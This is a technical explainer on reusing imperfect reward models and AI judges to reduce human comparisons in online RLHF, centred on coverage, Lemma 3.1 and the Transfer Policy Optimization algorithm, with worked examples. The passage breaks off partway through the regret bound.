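# Reusing Imperfect Reward Models to Reduce Human Feedback in Online RLHF

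## Online RLHF and the ways a borrowed reward model can enter it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training raises the probability of responses like the ones they picked. Online RLHF repeats this over many rounds, with annotators comparing responses from the latest version of the model in each round. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Reward transfer is the attempt to use fewer of them by reusing existing scoring models that agree only partly with the people whose preferences matter.

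A team with $1,000 to spend on aligning a news summariser could buy 769 human comparisons at $1.30 each, the estimate of crowdworkers' pay in *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026). Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries, and measured how often each model's summary beat a reference summary. After $1,000 worth of comparisons, two of the models still had win rates near zero, and the third, Qwen-2.5-7B, had dropped from 0.41 to 0.28. Qwen needed about 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800, to return to its starting win rate. A language model judged the summaries, and training used a fixed dataset without the online loop, so these numbers give only a sense of scale.

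The team already has three scorers: a formula that measures word overlap with an expert's summary, a reward model that somebody else trained on forum posts, and a large language model that can judge a pair of summaries for a cent or two. Each probably tracks readers' tastes to some degree, but nobody on the team knows how closely, and finding out also requires human comparisons.

### The loop

Training starts from a model that has already learned from demonstrations to follow instructions. RLHF treats it as a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and this first version serves as the *reference policy*. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, break a round of the online procedure into three steps:

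1. The current policy generates two responses to a new prompt, an annotator picks one, and the result joins a growing dataset.
2. The team fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a single number, to all the comparisons so far.
3. The team updates the policy to earn high scores from the new reward model, and the next round begins with the updated policy.

Some methods, most notably Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), merge the second and third steps by training the policy directly on the comparisons. Updating a large model after every judgement would be impractical, so *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes a batch version, in which annotators label a large set of pairs between updates. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) credits the Claude and Llama 2 projects with showing that repeating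 the procedure can significantly improve a model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process that is rarely completed in a single pass.

Repetition helps because a reward model is reliable only near the responses in its training data. Optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in that data, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that accurate predictions on the old distribution do not guarantee accurate ones on the new distribution. New comparisons of the policy's current outputs correct the reward model on those outputs.

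The weakness is in the first step, sampling. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), sampling is usually passive, so the pairs annotators receive depend only on the policy's own randomness. If the summariser, early in training, writes a very good summary one time in five hundred, annotators will spend nearly all their time ranking mediocre ones.

### Scores, the penalty and the optimal policy

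The standard theory assumes that a hidden score r*, the *true reward*, lies behind people's choices. The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into choice probabilities:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r*(a) − r*(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to choose either. A response that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one that leads by two points has an 88 per cent chance. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Giving each response the same score for all annotators is a simplification, since annotators disagree for reasons other than carelessness.

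The formula uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, as Liu and colleagues note. For example, adding five points to the reward of every summary of one article doesn't make any choice more or less likely. A constant offset in a borrowed scorer is therefore harmless, and only the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt matter.

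Training does not maximise the reward alone. The usual objective for a policy π subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref:

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π || π_ref)

E[r] is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses; it is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they diverge. The positive constant β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Without it, training can push the policy toward outputs that the reward model overrates. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the central work on reward transfer in online RLHF. It adds that the penalty preserves variety in the responses and protects the general knowledge the model acquired in pretraining.

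This objective has an exact solution:

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

Suppose the reference policy writes summary B twice as often as summary A, but A scores one point higher. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of A against B by e, about 2.7, so A becomes 1.4 times as common as B. With β = 0.2, the factor is e^5, about 148, so A becomes 74 times as common.

Put a borrowed scorer in the place of r and the same formula gives the *source policy*: the policy that would be optimal if this *source reward model* were the true reward. Its *value gap* is the amount by which it falls short under the real objective, J(π*) − J(π_source), where π* is the optimal policy for r* and both values of J use r*. Huang and colleagues prove an identity that gives the gap a more tangible meaning. Rearranging the solution shows that r* equals β · log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone.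 Substitute this into J, and π_ref cancels. What remains, for any policy π, is

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π || π*)

The value gap therefore measures how far a policy's typical responses are from the optimal policy's. A reward model can be badly wrong about responses that neither policy generates, with little effect on the gap.

*Regret* is the sum of the value gaps of all the policies used during training. Every policy counts because each one determined which responses annotators spent their time on. If regret after T rounds grows like √T, the average gap shrinks like 1/√T. Low regret also yields a good final model. Because J is concave, a policy that picks one of the T earlier policies at random for each response has a gap no larger than their average.

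### Where borrowed scores come from

The most obvious source of a borrowed reward model is a neighbouring task or language. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar et al., 2024) used reward models trained on one language to align models in another, on summarisation and open-ended dialogue. Human judges sometimes preferred the resulting models to those aligned with a same-language reward model. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee et al., 2024) similarly found that English reward models scored higher on average than reward models trained in the target language.

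A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge, taking instructions and two responses and returning a preference. Formulas such as ROUGE and BERTScore need even less computation. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with an expert's summary. BERTScore compares the two texts using a language model's internal representations, so a paraphrase can also score well. Both need an expert summary for comparison. Datasets such as XSum, a collection of news articles, include these summaries, but a team aligning a chatbot for open conversation usually has no such reference texts.

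A language model can serve as a scorer even if nobody asks it for a verdict. Turn the solution of the objective around, and any policy π yields a reward

r(a) = β · log(π(a)/π_0(a))

where π_0 is a comparison distribution that the team may choose freely. Insert this reward into the solution with π_0 as the reference, and π comes back out, so π is exactly the optimal policy for it. DPO rests on the same relation, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) mentions reward models built on the log ratio.

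The source policy depends on the choice of π_0. If π_0 is the summariser's reference policy, π_ref, the source policy is the borrowed language model. If π_0 is uniform over all responses, the reward is the log-probability plus a constant, and the source policy is proportional to π_ref · π, which concentrates on responses that are likely under both models. Huang and colleagues used log-probabilities as rewards in their experiments, with two larger T5 models as sources for a small one. A summary's log-probability is a sum of one non-positive term per token, so long summaries tend to score lower than short ones regardless of quality.

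### Four uses of a source

A team can use a borrowed reward model at four points in the online RLHF loop. Using it at two of these points can change the training objective.

The scorer can be used to propose responses while people still do the judging. In the theoretical algorithm of Huang and colleagues, either the online learner's policy or a transferred policy writes one response of each pair, the reference policy writes the other, and the label always comes from the true preferences. A team without the resources to train a source policy can roughly imitate one with best-of-N sampling, which generates N summaries and keeps the one the scorer rates highest. The source affects which responses annotators see but not which one they pick, so the reward model is still fitted to human choices. Given enough comparisons, and a reward model flexible enough to represent r*, the target of training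 does not change. A poor scorer still wastes annotators' time on bad summaries, which matters when only 769 comparisons are available.

Alternatively, the scorer supplies the labels. This does change the target, because the reward model fits whatever process produced the choices. Suppose people prefer summary A to summary B 80 per cent of the time, but the scorer picks A only 30 per cent of the time. If each source supplies half the labels, A wins 55 per cent of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.20, and more data from the same mixture won't correct this. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as this discrepancy between the AI's preference probability and the human one. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) work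 with several imperfect labellers at once and cap the total discrepancy each may accumulate over training.

A third possibility is to add the scorer's output to the training reward, so that the policy maximises r_human + λ · r_source for some weight λ. The solution then becomes

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(λ · r_source(a)/β) · exp(r_human(a)/β)

The first two factors together act as a new reference policy that is already tilted towards the source. This shifts the target policy, and the shift remains unless λ falls to zero as human data accumulates. A team might accept that, because a reward model fitted to a few hundred comparisons is itself very inaccurate, and a consistent error from the source may be smaller than the erratic error it replaces. Liu and colleagues describe a related method in which practitioners average several reward models. Averaging is meant to make the policy less sensitive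 to the quirks of any one model, but it does not remove quirks that the models share.

The last option is to initialize the new reward model with the source's weights, without using its scores. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the usual training procedure, which starts from an existing checkpoint, attaches a new output layer with random weights, and then fits the comparisons. If the checkpoint is a borrowed reward model, the network begins with features already tuned to judge text and may need fewer comparisons to reach a given accuracy. *GRAM* (2025) describes a related idea, a broadly trained foundation model that later reward models can build on. The training objective still depends only on human choices, so the target is still r* in principle. With little human data, however, the checkpoint can still affect the result, since 769 comparisons may be too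 few to undo the effects of its earlier training.

### Saving human judgements and replacing them

Using a scorer for labels overlaps with a different project, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model's preferences replace people's entirely. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The gap has since widened, with Banerjee and colleagues spending about $0.02 on each synthetic summarisation pair, including generation. Borrowed reward models can replace people in the same way. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, optimises its policy against a public reward model with a length penalty and collects no new human labels.

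Huang and colleagues distinguish their problem from RLAIF, which aligns a policy with a surrogate reward. They use the surrogate to speed up alignment with the human reward. Lee and colleagues reported that RLAIF performed on a par with human feedback in summarisation and dialogue, but even then the finished model has learned something different. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that with AI labels, the model's preferences trace back to whichever artefact produced the labels rather than to a sample of people.

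Even if good AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, this does not settle whether they can replace human feedback, because agreement rates do not distinguish random errors from systematic ones. In a small check by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers agreed on 60 per cent of 50 summary comparisons, while the AI judge used for evaluation matched one of them on 78 per cent and the other on 66. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers the rule of thumb that human data is high in noise and low in bias, and noise averages out over many labels. An AI judge with the same agreement rate may err in one direction every time, perhaps towards longer summaries, and *ABC-Align* (2026) stresses that more labels from the same judge do not remove such an error.

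Combining human and AI labels in one dataset does not always help. When Lee and colleagues did this, the resulting policy won slightly under half of its comparisons against the one trained on human feedback alone. Statistical correction using a set of human labels can remove the bias in AI labels, but it may only modestly reduce the number of human labels needed. *ABC-Align* cites a 2025 proof that if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can more than halve that number, however many AI labels are available.

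That limit applies to AI labels, so it does not constrain a scorer that only proposes responses. The number of human comparisons such a scorer can save depends instead on coverage, which is how often its source policy generates responses that are likely under the optimal policy.

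## Theory: why a policy with a small value gap collects useful data

In the earlier summariser example, the reference policy writes a very good summary once in five hundred attempts. Suppose the optimal policy writes it half the time. Among 769 summaries from the reference policy, annotators will see it once or twice, and its estimated reward will depend on those one or two judgements. If a borrowed scorer's source policy writes it one time in ten, annotators will see it about 77 times for the same money.

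The *coverage coefficient* turns this difference into a number. For a policy p that generates the data, it is

Cov(p) = E[π*(a)/p(a)], with the response a drawn from the optimal policy π*

With many prompts, we also average over them. The coefficient equals 1 when p and π* are identical, and it grows as p becomes less likely to produce the responses that π* produces often. In the example, it is about 125 for the reference policy and 2.8 for the source policy, assuming all three policies divide their remaining probability among the other summaries in the same proportions.

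### Coverage and the number of comparisons

A reward model fitted to data from p is accurate on average over p's responses, but the learner needs it to be accurate over the responses of π*. Let e(a) be the error in the estimated reward of response a, measured relative to a reference response because comparisons reveal only differences. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality connects the two averages:

E_π*[|e|] ≤ √Cov(p) · √(E_p[e²])

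The last factor falls roughly as 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. A policy with twice the coverage coefficient therefore needs about twice as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

Accuracy on the optimal policy's responses would not be enough if the reward model greatly overrated a response that p almost never wrote. Offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset, guard against this with pessimism. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm that subtracts a margin from each response's estimated reward. The margin shrinks as the data contains more examples of that response. One lucky estimate then cannot make a rare response look best, so the data only has to cover what the optimal policy writes.

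Ji and colleagues also show how the value gap depends on coverage when the learner observes noisy rewards directly. They measure coverage with a stricter coefficient C, the largest value of π*/p instead of the average. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of prompts and responses, the gap after n samples is proportional to C/(βn) under strong regularisation and to √(C/n) under weak regularisation. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. In both regimes, halving C halves the data needed for a given gap.

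Error depends on coverage in a similar way when the data are comparisons. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove that a method restricted to pairs sampled from the starting policy has a worst-case error of at least order √(C/n), where C is now a coverage coefficient based on features of the responses. Huang and colleagues use a weaker offline guarantee, in which the gap shrinks like Cov/√n, so the amount of data needed grows with the square of the coverage coefficient. The extra factor probably arises because the method has to set its degree of pessimism without knowing the coverage.

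### Lemma 3.1

Nobody can compute Cov(p) during training, since π* is unknown. Huang and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 bounds it by the value gap, which is at least something that human comparisons can estimate. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, then for any candidate policy p, including any source policy,

Cov(p) ≤ 1 + κ(e^(2R/β)) · (J(π*) − J(p))/β, where κ(x) = (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − log x)

As the value gap falls to zero, the coverage coefficient falls to 1. A policy with a high value on the regularised objective is therefore also, to some extent, good for collecting data. Based on this, Huang and colleagues sample from whichever available policy has the highest value.

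For arbitrary policies, coverage can be infinite even when KL(p || π*) is small. The value gap, β · KL(p || π*), is an average over responses generated by p, so a response that p almost never generates has little effect on it, however likely that response is under π*. Coverage is an average over responses generated by π*, so the responses that inflate it most are those that are likely under π* but that p almost never generates.

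The KL penalty rules out that combination by limiting which policies are worth considering. The optimal policy for a reward r is π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If r lies between 0 and R, then exp(r/β) and Z both lie between 1 and e^(R/β), so the probability the policy gives any response is within a factor of e^(R/β) of the reference policy's. This holds for π*, for every source policy and, by assumption, for every policy the learner considers, so π*/p never exceeds e^(2R/β).

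From there the proof takes three steps. First, Cov(p) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence of π* from p, a standard measure of distance between distributions. Second, if π*/p has a finite maximum ζ, two inequalities that Sason and Verdú proved for general distributions apply. One bounds the chi-squared divergence by a multiple of KL(π* || p), and the other bounds KL(π* || p) by a multiple of KL(p || π*). Multiplying the two constants gives κ(ζ). Third, ζ is at most e^(2R/β) and κ is increasing, so replacing ζ with e^(2R/β) gives a bound that holds for every candidate.

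### A worked example

The arithmetic in this example is original. There is one prompt with three possible responses, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 0.5. The true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the optimal policy's probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The learner could sample from the reference policy, from a source that scores the responses 0.8, 0.6 and 0, or from a source that reverses the true order with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.

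| Policy that generates the data | Value gap | Coverage | Lemma 3.1 | Lemma 3.1 with the actual largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source scoring 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.019 | 1.07 | 3.2 | 1.09 |
| Reference policy | 0.154 | 1.53 | 18.9 | 2.0 |
| Source with the order reversed | 0.575 | 5.17 | 67.6 | 11.7 |

The coverage coefficient rises with the value gap, as the lemma suggests. By the Cauchy-Schwarz argument, the reversed source needs nearly five times as much data as the good source for the same guarantee, and more than three times as much as using no source.

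However, the lemma's bound is very loose. With R = 1, the constant κ(e⁴) is about 58, which gives a bound of 67.6 for the reversed source. This is worse than the trivial bound of e⁴ ≈ 54.6, which is the maximum of π*/p and therefore also bounds its average. The lemma's bound is worse than the trivial one whenever the value gap is at least β, because κ(x) is always greater than x − 1.

Most of the slack comes from the last step of the proof. No response is more than 1.25 times rarer under the good source than under π*, but the lemma allows for a factor of 54.6. Using 1.25 in κ instead gives a bound of 1.09, close to the true value of 1.07. A learner can't do this in practice, because the largest ratio depends on π*.

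Huang and colleagues also prove a second bound for source policies, which they do not use elsewhere. It depends on the errors in the source's scores:

Cov(p) ≤ (E_π*[exp(|r*(a) − r(a) − b|/β)])²

for one prompt, where b is whatever constant makes the right-hand side smallest. In the example this gives 1.55 for the good source, 3.5 for the reference policy (a source that gives every response the same score) and 17.9 for the reversed source. All three improve on Lemma 3.1. The constant b absorbs any uniform offset in the scorer, and the average weights errors by how often π* writes the response.

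### What happens as β shrinks

The lemma's constant κ grows exponentially with R/β. If the reward range R is 1 and β is 0.1, κ is about 485 million, and the lemma guarantees a coverage coefficient below 2 only when the value gap is under two ten-billionths of a reward point.

With the same three responses and β set to 0.1, the good source's value gap is now 0.024 and its true coverage coefficient is 1.12, while the lemma's bound is about 115 million. The reversed source's coefficient rises from 5.17 to almost 22,000. Weak regularisation can therefore make a bad source extremely wasteful, but the lemma's bound is far too loose to distinguish it from a good one.

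A better proof could not remove all of this. Suppose the reference policy writes an excellent summary A once in a thousand attempts and otherwise writes two mediocre summaries, B and C, equally often. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and β is again 0.5. One scorer wrongly ranks A last, giving the summaries 0, 1 and 1. Its source policy has a value gap of only 0.0033, because even the optimal policy writes A just seven times in a thousand. The source policy's coverage coefficient is 1.38, and the lemma's bound is 1.39. These two numbers converge as A becomes rarer, so the constant cannot be lowered without a further assumption.

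Choosing sources by value can also favour a scorer that underrates an excellent response. Another scorer rates A correctly but overrates B, giving scores of 1, 0.4 and 0. Its coverage coefficient is only 1.17, but its value gap is 0.037, eleven times larger than the previous scorer's, so the selection rule picks the previous scorer. The rule is still a reasonable way to keep regret low, because regret is measured by value gaps and A contributes little to the value when β is 0.5. A team that puts more weight on finding rare, excellent responses than the regularised objective does would want a different rule.

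*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) studies a KL-regularised learner that samples from the optimal policy for its current reward estimate, with no bonus for trying uncertain responses. For rewards between 0 and 1, the learner's regret bound contains the factor e^(2/β), which also appears in κ. In the paper's comparison with a learner that adds an exploration bonus, the greedy learner has the better guarantee under strong regularisation and the worse one as regularisation weakens. This compares upper bounds, so it doesn't settle which method performs better on a given task. It does suggest that a high value is a less reliable substitute for deliberate exploration when β is small relative to the range of rewards.

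Kim and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, any learner starting from the reference policy needs a number of samples exponential in 1/β. Those proofs use a reference policy that is unlikely to produce the best response even once. A reused reward model could help because the learner could start instead from a source policy that already produces that response.

### Without the KL penalty

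The link between value and coverage disappears when β = 0. Huang and colleagues give a counterexample with one best response and several others that are worse by an arbitrarily small amount. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always generates the best response. A policy that always generates one of the others is nearly optimal, but its coverage coefficient is infinite.

Suppose summary A scores 1 and summary B scores 0.999. A policy that always writes B loses only 0.001, but even a million samples from it will never include A, so they do nothing to reduce any uncertainty about A's score.

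When β is 0.5 and the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the optimal policy also writes each about half the time. The policy that always writes B then has a value gap of 0.35, because of the penalty for never writing A. Its coverage coefficient is still infinite, even though its value gap is finite. The limit on probability ratios excludes this policy. With R = 1, every candidate policy must write A at least 6.8 per cent of the time, so its coverage coefficient cannot exceed about 4.

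*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) attributes the success of greedy sampling to the same property. Under the penalty, every policy that could be optimal is random to some degree and stays within a fixed factor of the reference policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, theorists usually consider only deterministic optimal policies, and the ratio between two of those can be infinite.

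### Earlier theory of transfer

Before this work, theorists studying transfer in reinforcement learning needed assumptions about how the source resembled the new task. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) gives the learner a prediction of how much reward each action will bring. The improved guarantee requires this prediction to be a "distillation", which in its exact form means the prediction does not underestimate the best action. The prediction may be wrong about other actions, but the guarantee weakens as the number of overrated actions grows.

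They justify the condition with an example. Of A actions, one is worth 1 and the others are worth 1 − Δ for some small Δ, but the prediction is 1 − Δ for every action. The prediction is wrong only about the best action, yet the learner must search as long as it would have with no prediction. If the single error is about an inferior action instead, the regret can be smaller by a factor of roughly A. The number of errors in a source is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness.

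Golowich and Moitra's algorithm can also tolerate a prediction that violates the condition, but more protection against bad predictions means less benefit from good ones. In the single-state version, a parameter λ sets how much the learner explores before it relies on the prediction. With λ = 0.01, one term of the regret bound for good predictions is ten times smaller than the usual √(AT), while the bound for arbitrary predictions is ten times larger.

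Huang and He (2023), in *Robust Knowledge Transfer in Tiered RL*, derive a related condition for a learner that solves a source task and a target task in parallel. The optimal value in the source task must be at least that of the target task, within a small tolerance. They prove that without this condition no algorithm can both keep regret constant when the tasks are identical and keep it sublinear when they are not. To keep regret constant, the learner has to stop trying alternatives to the source task's optimal action after finitely many attempts. It therefore fails to discover that one of those alternatives is better in some other target task. The proof holds even if the learner knows the source task perfectly.

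Lemma 3.1 does not require such a condition on the source. A bad source has a large value gap, which the learner can check for directly. The learner also cannot stop generating any response entirely, because every candidate policy gives it at least some minimum positive probability.

Part of the improvement, however, comes from an easier goal. In Golowich and Moitra's example with ten actions, one action is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0.95. Without a penalty, choosing at random loses 0.045 per attempt on average, so finding the best action matters. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy chooses the best action only 10.9 per cent of the time, and a learner that keeps choosing at random has a value gap of about 0.0002. The regularised problem requires little search, so the older lower bounds and the newer guarantees apply to different problems.

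### How well the assumptions fit language models

The bound on rewards is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. A borrowed reward model's scores may have no natural upper limit, although a team can clip them. The problem is worse when the reward is a log-probability. A 30-token summary has a log-probability of about −21 if the average token has probability 0.5, and about −36 if it has probability 0.3. With β = 1, this 15-point difference alone puts the lemma's constant above ten trillion.

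Length creates a similar problem for coverage. If two policies choose tokens independently, KL adds up over the tokens while the coverage coefficient multiplies, so a coefficient of 1.05 per token becomes 11.5 over 50 tokens. Real tokens depend on one another, but two models that seem close token by token can still have poor coverage over whole responses.

Best-of-N sampling also breaks the ratio limit, because it can make low-scored responses arbitrarily rare. In the three-response example, if the scorer ranks the responses correctly, best-of-2 has a coverage coefficient of 1.05. Best-of-4 has a coefficient of 1.53, the same as the unassisted reference policy, because the lowest-ranked response almost disappears from the data. If the scorer reverses the order, best-of-4 has a coefficient of 36, compared with 5.17 for the source policy. A team that uses best-of-N instead of a trained source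 policy should probably keep N small until it has some evidence about the scorer's accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also assume that the learner can represent the optimal policy, π*. The inequality in Lemma 3.1 doesn't depend on this, because their proof covers every policy that respects the ratio limit, but the assumption matters when the data is used later. If a small summarisation model can't express π*, data that covers π* well may not cover the best policy the model can express. Kim and colleagues make the same assumption and note that without it their results carry an additional error term.

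The lemma concerns only rewards and policies, so it doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model of how annotators turn rewards into choices. The model matters when estimating r* from those choices. Under it, annotators pick a response whose reward is five points higher 99.3 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is six points higher 99.8 per cent of the time. Telling these gaps apart takes a great many comparisons, which is one reason the offline guarantee contains a factor of e^(2R).

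A version of the lemma even survives when no reward exists at all, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wu and colleagues treat this case as a game between two policies, each trying to write the preferred response while paying the KL penalty. The equilibrium policy has the same form as before, with the probability of beating the equilibrium policy in the place of the reward. That probability lies between 0 and 1, so the ratio limit holds with R = 1. If the value gap is the amount a policy loses against its strongest opponent, it is at least β · KL(p || π*), since the equilibrium policy is one of the possible opponents. The rest of the proof then goes through unchanged. (This last step is an original deduction; Wu and colleagues prove the ratio limit and use it for a different purpose.)

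Probability ratios may also not be the right measure of coverage. They treat two summaries that differ by a comma as unrelated, although a reward model that learns about one also learns about the other. Theorists can instead measure coverage by how much the data still allows reward models in a class to disagree about the optimal policy's responses. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) constructs cases where this second measure stays constant while the largest probability ratio grows without limit, and others where the second measure is larger by a factor of the number of features. Ratios can therefore overstate or understate the difficulty of learning. For language models, they seem more likely to overstate it, because similar responses have so much in common.

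Kim and colleagues measure coverage using features and still find that being near the optimum helps. They analyse online DPO for policies that are linear in a fixed set of features. If each batch is large enough, every update moves the policy into a region with better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. The number of comparisons needed for error ε then grows like log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for a learner that samples only from the starting policy. The minimum batch size depends on how far the starting policy may be from the optimum, and a good source could reduce that distance.

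The same work includes a sampler that does not use value. It chooses pairs whose features differ in the most informative directions, and it reaches its guarantee in two rounds without depending on coverage. This shows that useful data need not come from a high-value policy. However, the sampler requires features that are known in advance, so it is harder to apply to a large language model than a reused reward model is. A team can estimate value from the comparisons it is already buying, and Huang and colleagues' Transfer Policy Optimization algorithm uses such estimates to choose among sources.

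## Theory: the Transfer Policy Optimization algorithm and its guarantees

Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO) uses some of its human labels for ordinary online learning and the rest for responses from whichever existing policy currently looks best. The candidates are the source policies and one that TPO computes from the comparisons collected so far. People label every comparison, whichever policy generated the responses, so a run of 6,000 rounds needs 6,000 human judgements with or without source policies. TPO can therefore reduce labelling only by reaching a good policy in fewer rounds.

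### One block of rounds

Huang and colleagues divide the T rounds into blocks of N rounds each. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the share of each block used for ordinary online learning. With N = 100 and α = 0.2, a block has 20 online rounds followed by 80 transfer rounds.

1. In an online round, a standard algorithm chooses the policy, using only the comparisons from its own earlier rounds. The main example is XPO (Exploratory Preference Optimization), a relative of DPO that adds an incentive to explore.
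2. In a transfer round, TPO estimates the value of every candidate from all the comparisons so far and chooses the candidate with the highest estimate.
3. In every round, the chosen policy writes one response to a new prompt, the reference policy writes the other, and an annotator picks between them.

After the last block, TPO applies an offline method to all T comparisons and returns the resulting policy, which doesn't have to be one of the policies that collected the data.

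To estimate values, TPO first fits a reward model r̂ to all the comparisons. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so TPO estimates how much a policy p gains over the reference policy:

V(p) = E_p[r̂] − E_ref[r̂] − β · KL(p || π_ref)

Computing the estimate takes no further human labels, because the team can sample responses from both policies and score them with r̂. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the data covers p's responses.

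### Optimism for sources, pessimism for the self-transfer policy

For each source policy, TPO adds a bonus to the estimated gain:

16e^(2R) · √(log(|Π|WT/δ) / N_w)

Here N_w is the number of rounds that have used source w, W is the number of sources, |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. An unused source has an infinite bonus, so TPO tries every source at least once. With high probability, the total is at least the source's true gain and exceeds it by an amount that shrinks like 1/√N_w.

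Suppose for simplicity that the bonus is 1/√N_w. Source A has 400 uses, an estimated gain of 0.10 and a bonus of 0.05. Source B has 25 uses, an estimated gain of 0.02 and a bonus of 0.20. TPO chooses B because its total is 0.22, while A's is 0.15. If B's estimated gain stays at 0.02, its total falls below A's after 35 more rounds. An overestimate corrects itself because it leads TPO to collect the data that disproves it. An underestimate might not, since TPO could stop choosing a source that did badly in its first few comparisons.

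The policy computed from TPO's own data keeps changing, so counting its past uses would reveal little about the current version, and the data may hardly cover that version's responses. TPO therefore uses a lower bound on the policy's gain, obtained from an offline method called RPO. For each policy, RPO finds the reward function that gives the policy its lowest value while still fitting the comparisons reasonably well. It then picks the policy whose worst-case value is highest. By assumption, the true reward r* is one of the functions RPO considers, so the worst-case value can exceed the true value only by as much as r* misfits the data, and TPO subtracts a margin to cover that excess.

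If this lower bound is higher than every source's optimistic estimate, the new policy is, with high probability, at least as good as the best source, so TPO can switch to it with little risk. Relying on the lower bound may delay the switch, but the best source is still available in the meantime.

The constants in these formulas are too large to be practical in training. With R = 1, the factor in front of the square root is about 118. With four sources, 769 comparisons and a 5 per cent chance of failure, a source used 192 times would still have a bonus above 28, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. TPO would use two sources whose values differed by 0.1 almost equally often, so it would simply rotate through the sources. Solving RPO's optimisation problem before every transfer round also takes too much computation for a large model, and Huang and colleagues use a simpler selection rule in their experiments.

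### Learning from the learner's own data

Huang and colleagues call the use of this extra candidate *self-transfer*. Their Theorem 3.2 bounds the value gap of a policy that RPO computes from T comparisons. If G is the average value gap of the policies that collected the data, the new policy's gap is at most of order

e^(2R) · (1 + κ(e^(2R/β)) · G/β) / √T

The bracketed term is Lemma 3.1's bound on the coverage coefficient, applied to the mixture of all those policies. A good online learner brings G towards zero, so the bracketed term falls towards 1 and the gap shrinks like e^(2R)/√T.

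Earlier analyses of online RLHF usually consider a policy picked at random from the T policies, whose expected gap is the average G. For a learner such as XPO, that average shrinks like √(C/T), where C measures the complexity of the policy class. For the self-transfer policy, the factor C eventually drops out of this rate. The average includes every poor policy from the early rounds, but an offline method can learn from the comparisons those policies produced without imitating them.

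The theory may guarantee good coverage only after a very long time. Corollary E.6 covers online learners whose regret is a coefficient times √T and requires T to be at least of order (coefficient)² · κ²/β². With R = 1 and β = 0.5, a learner whose coefficient is 1 would need about 13,400 comparisons. With β = 0.1, it would need more than 10^19. These thresholds depend on the loose constant in Lemma 3.1, so good coverage probably arrives much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show when.

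The claim of independence from class complexity also needs two qualifications. First, the notation hides the logarithm of |Π|, which for a neural network grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Second, a team could get a rate without C from the reference policy alone, with no online learning. The ratio limit keeps that policy's coverage coefficient at or below e^(R/β), so RPO applied to its responses would have a gap of order e^(2R) · e^(R/β)/√T. Self-transfer can reduce the e^(R/β) factor to about 1, which matters much more when β is 0.1 and the factor can reach 22,000 than when β is 0.5 and it is at most 7.4.

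### The regret bound

Theorem 4.3 bounds the regret of the whole algorithm after t rounds. Write D for the value gap of the best source and Δ_w for the gap of source w. Up to logarithms and numerical constants, the regret is at most the sum of

- **online rounds:** R · e^(2R) · √(αCt)
- **the best available candidate:** the sum, over transfer rounds, of min(D, ι), where ι = R · e^(2R) · min(Cov, √C/α)/√t
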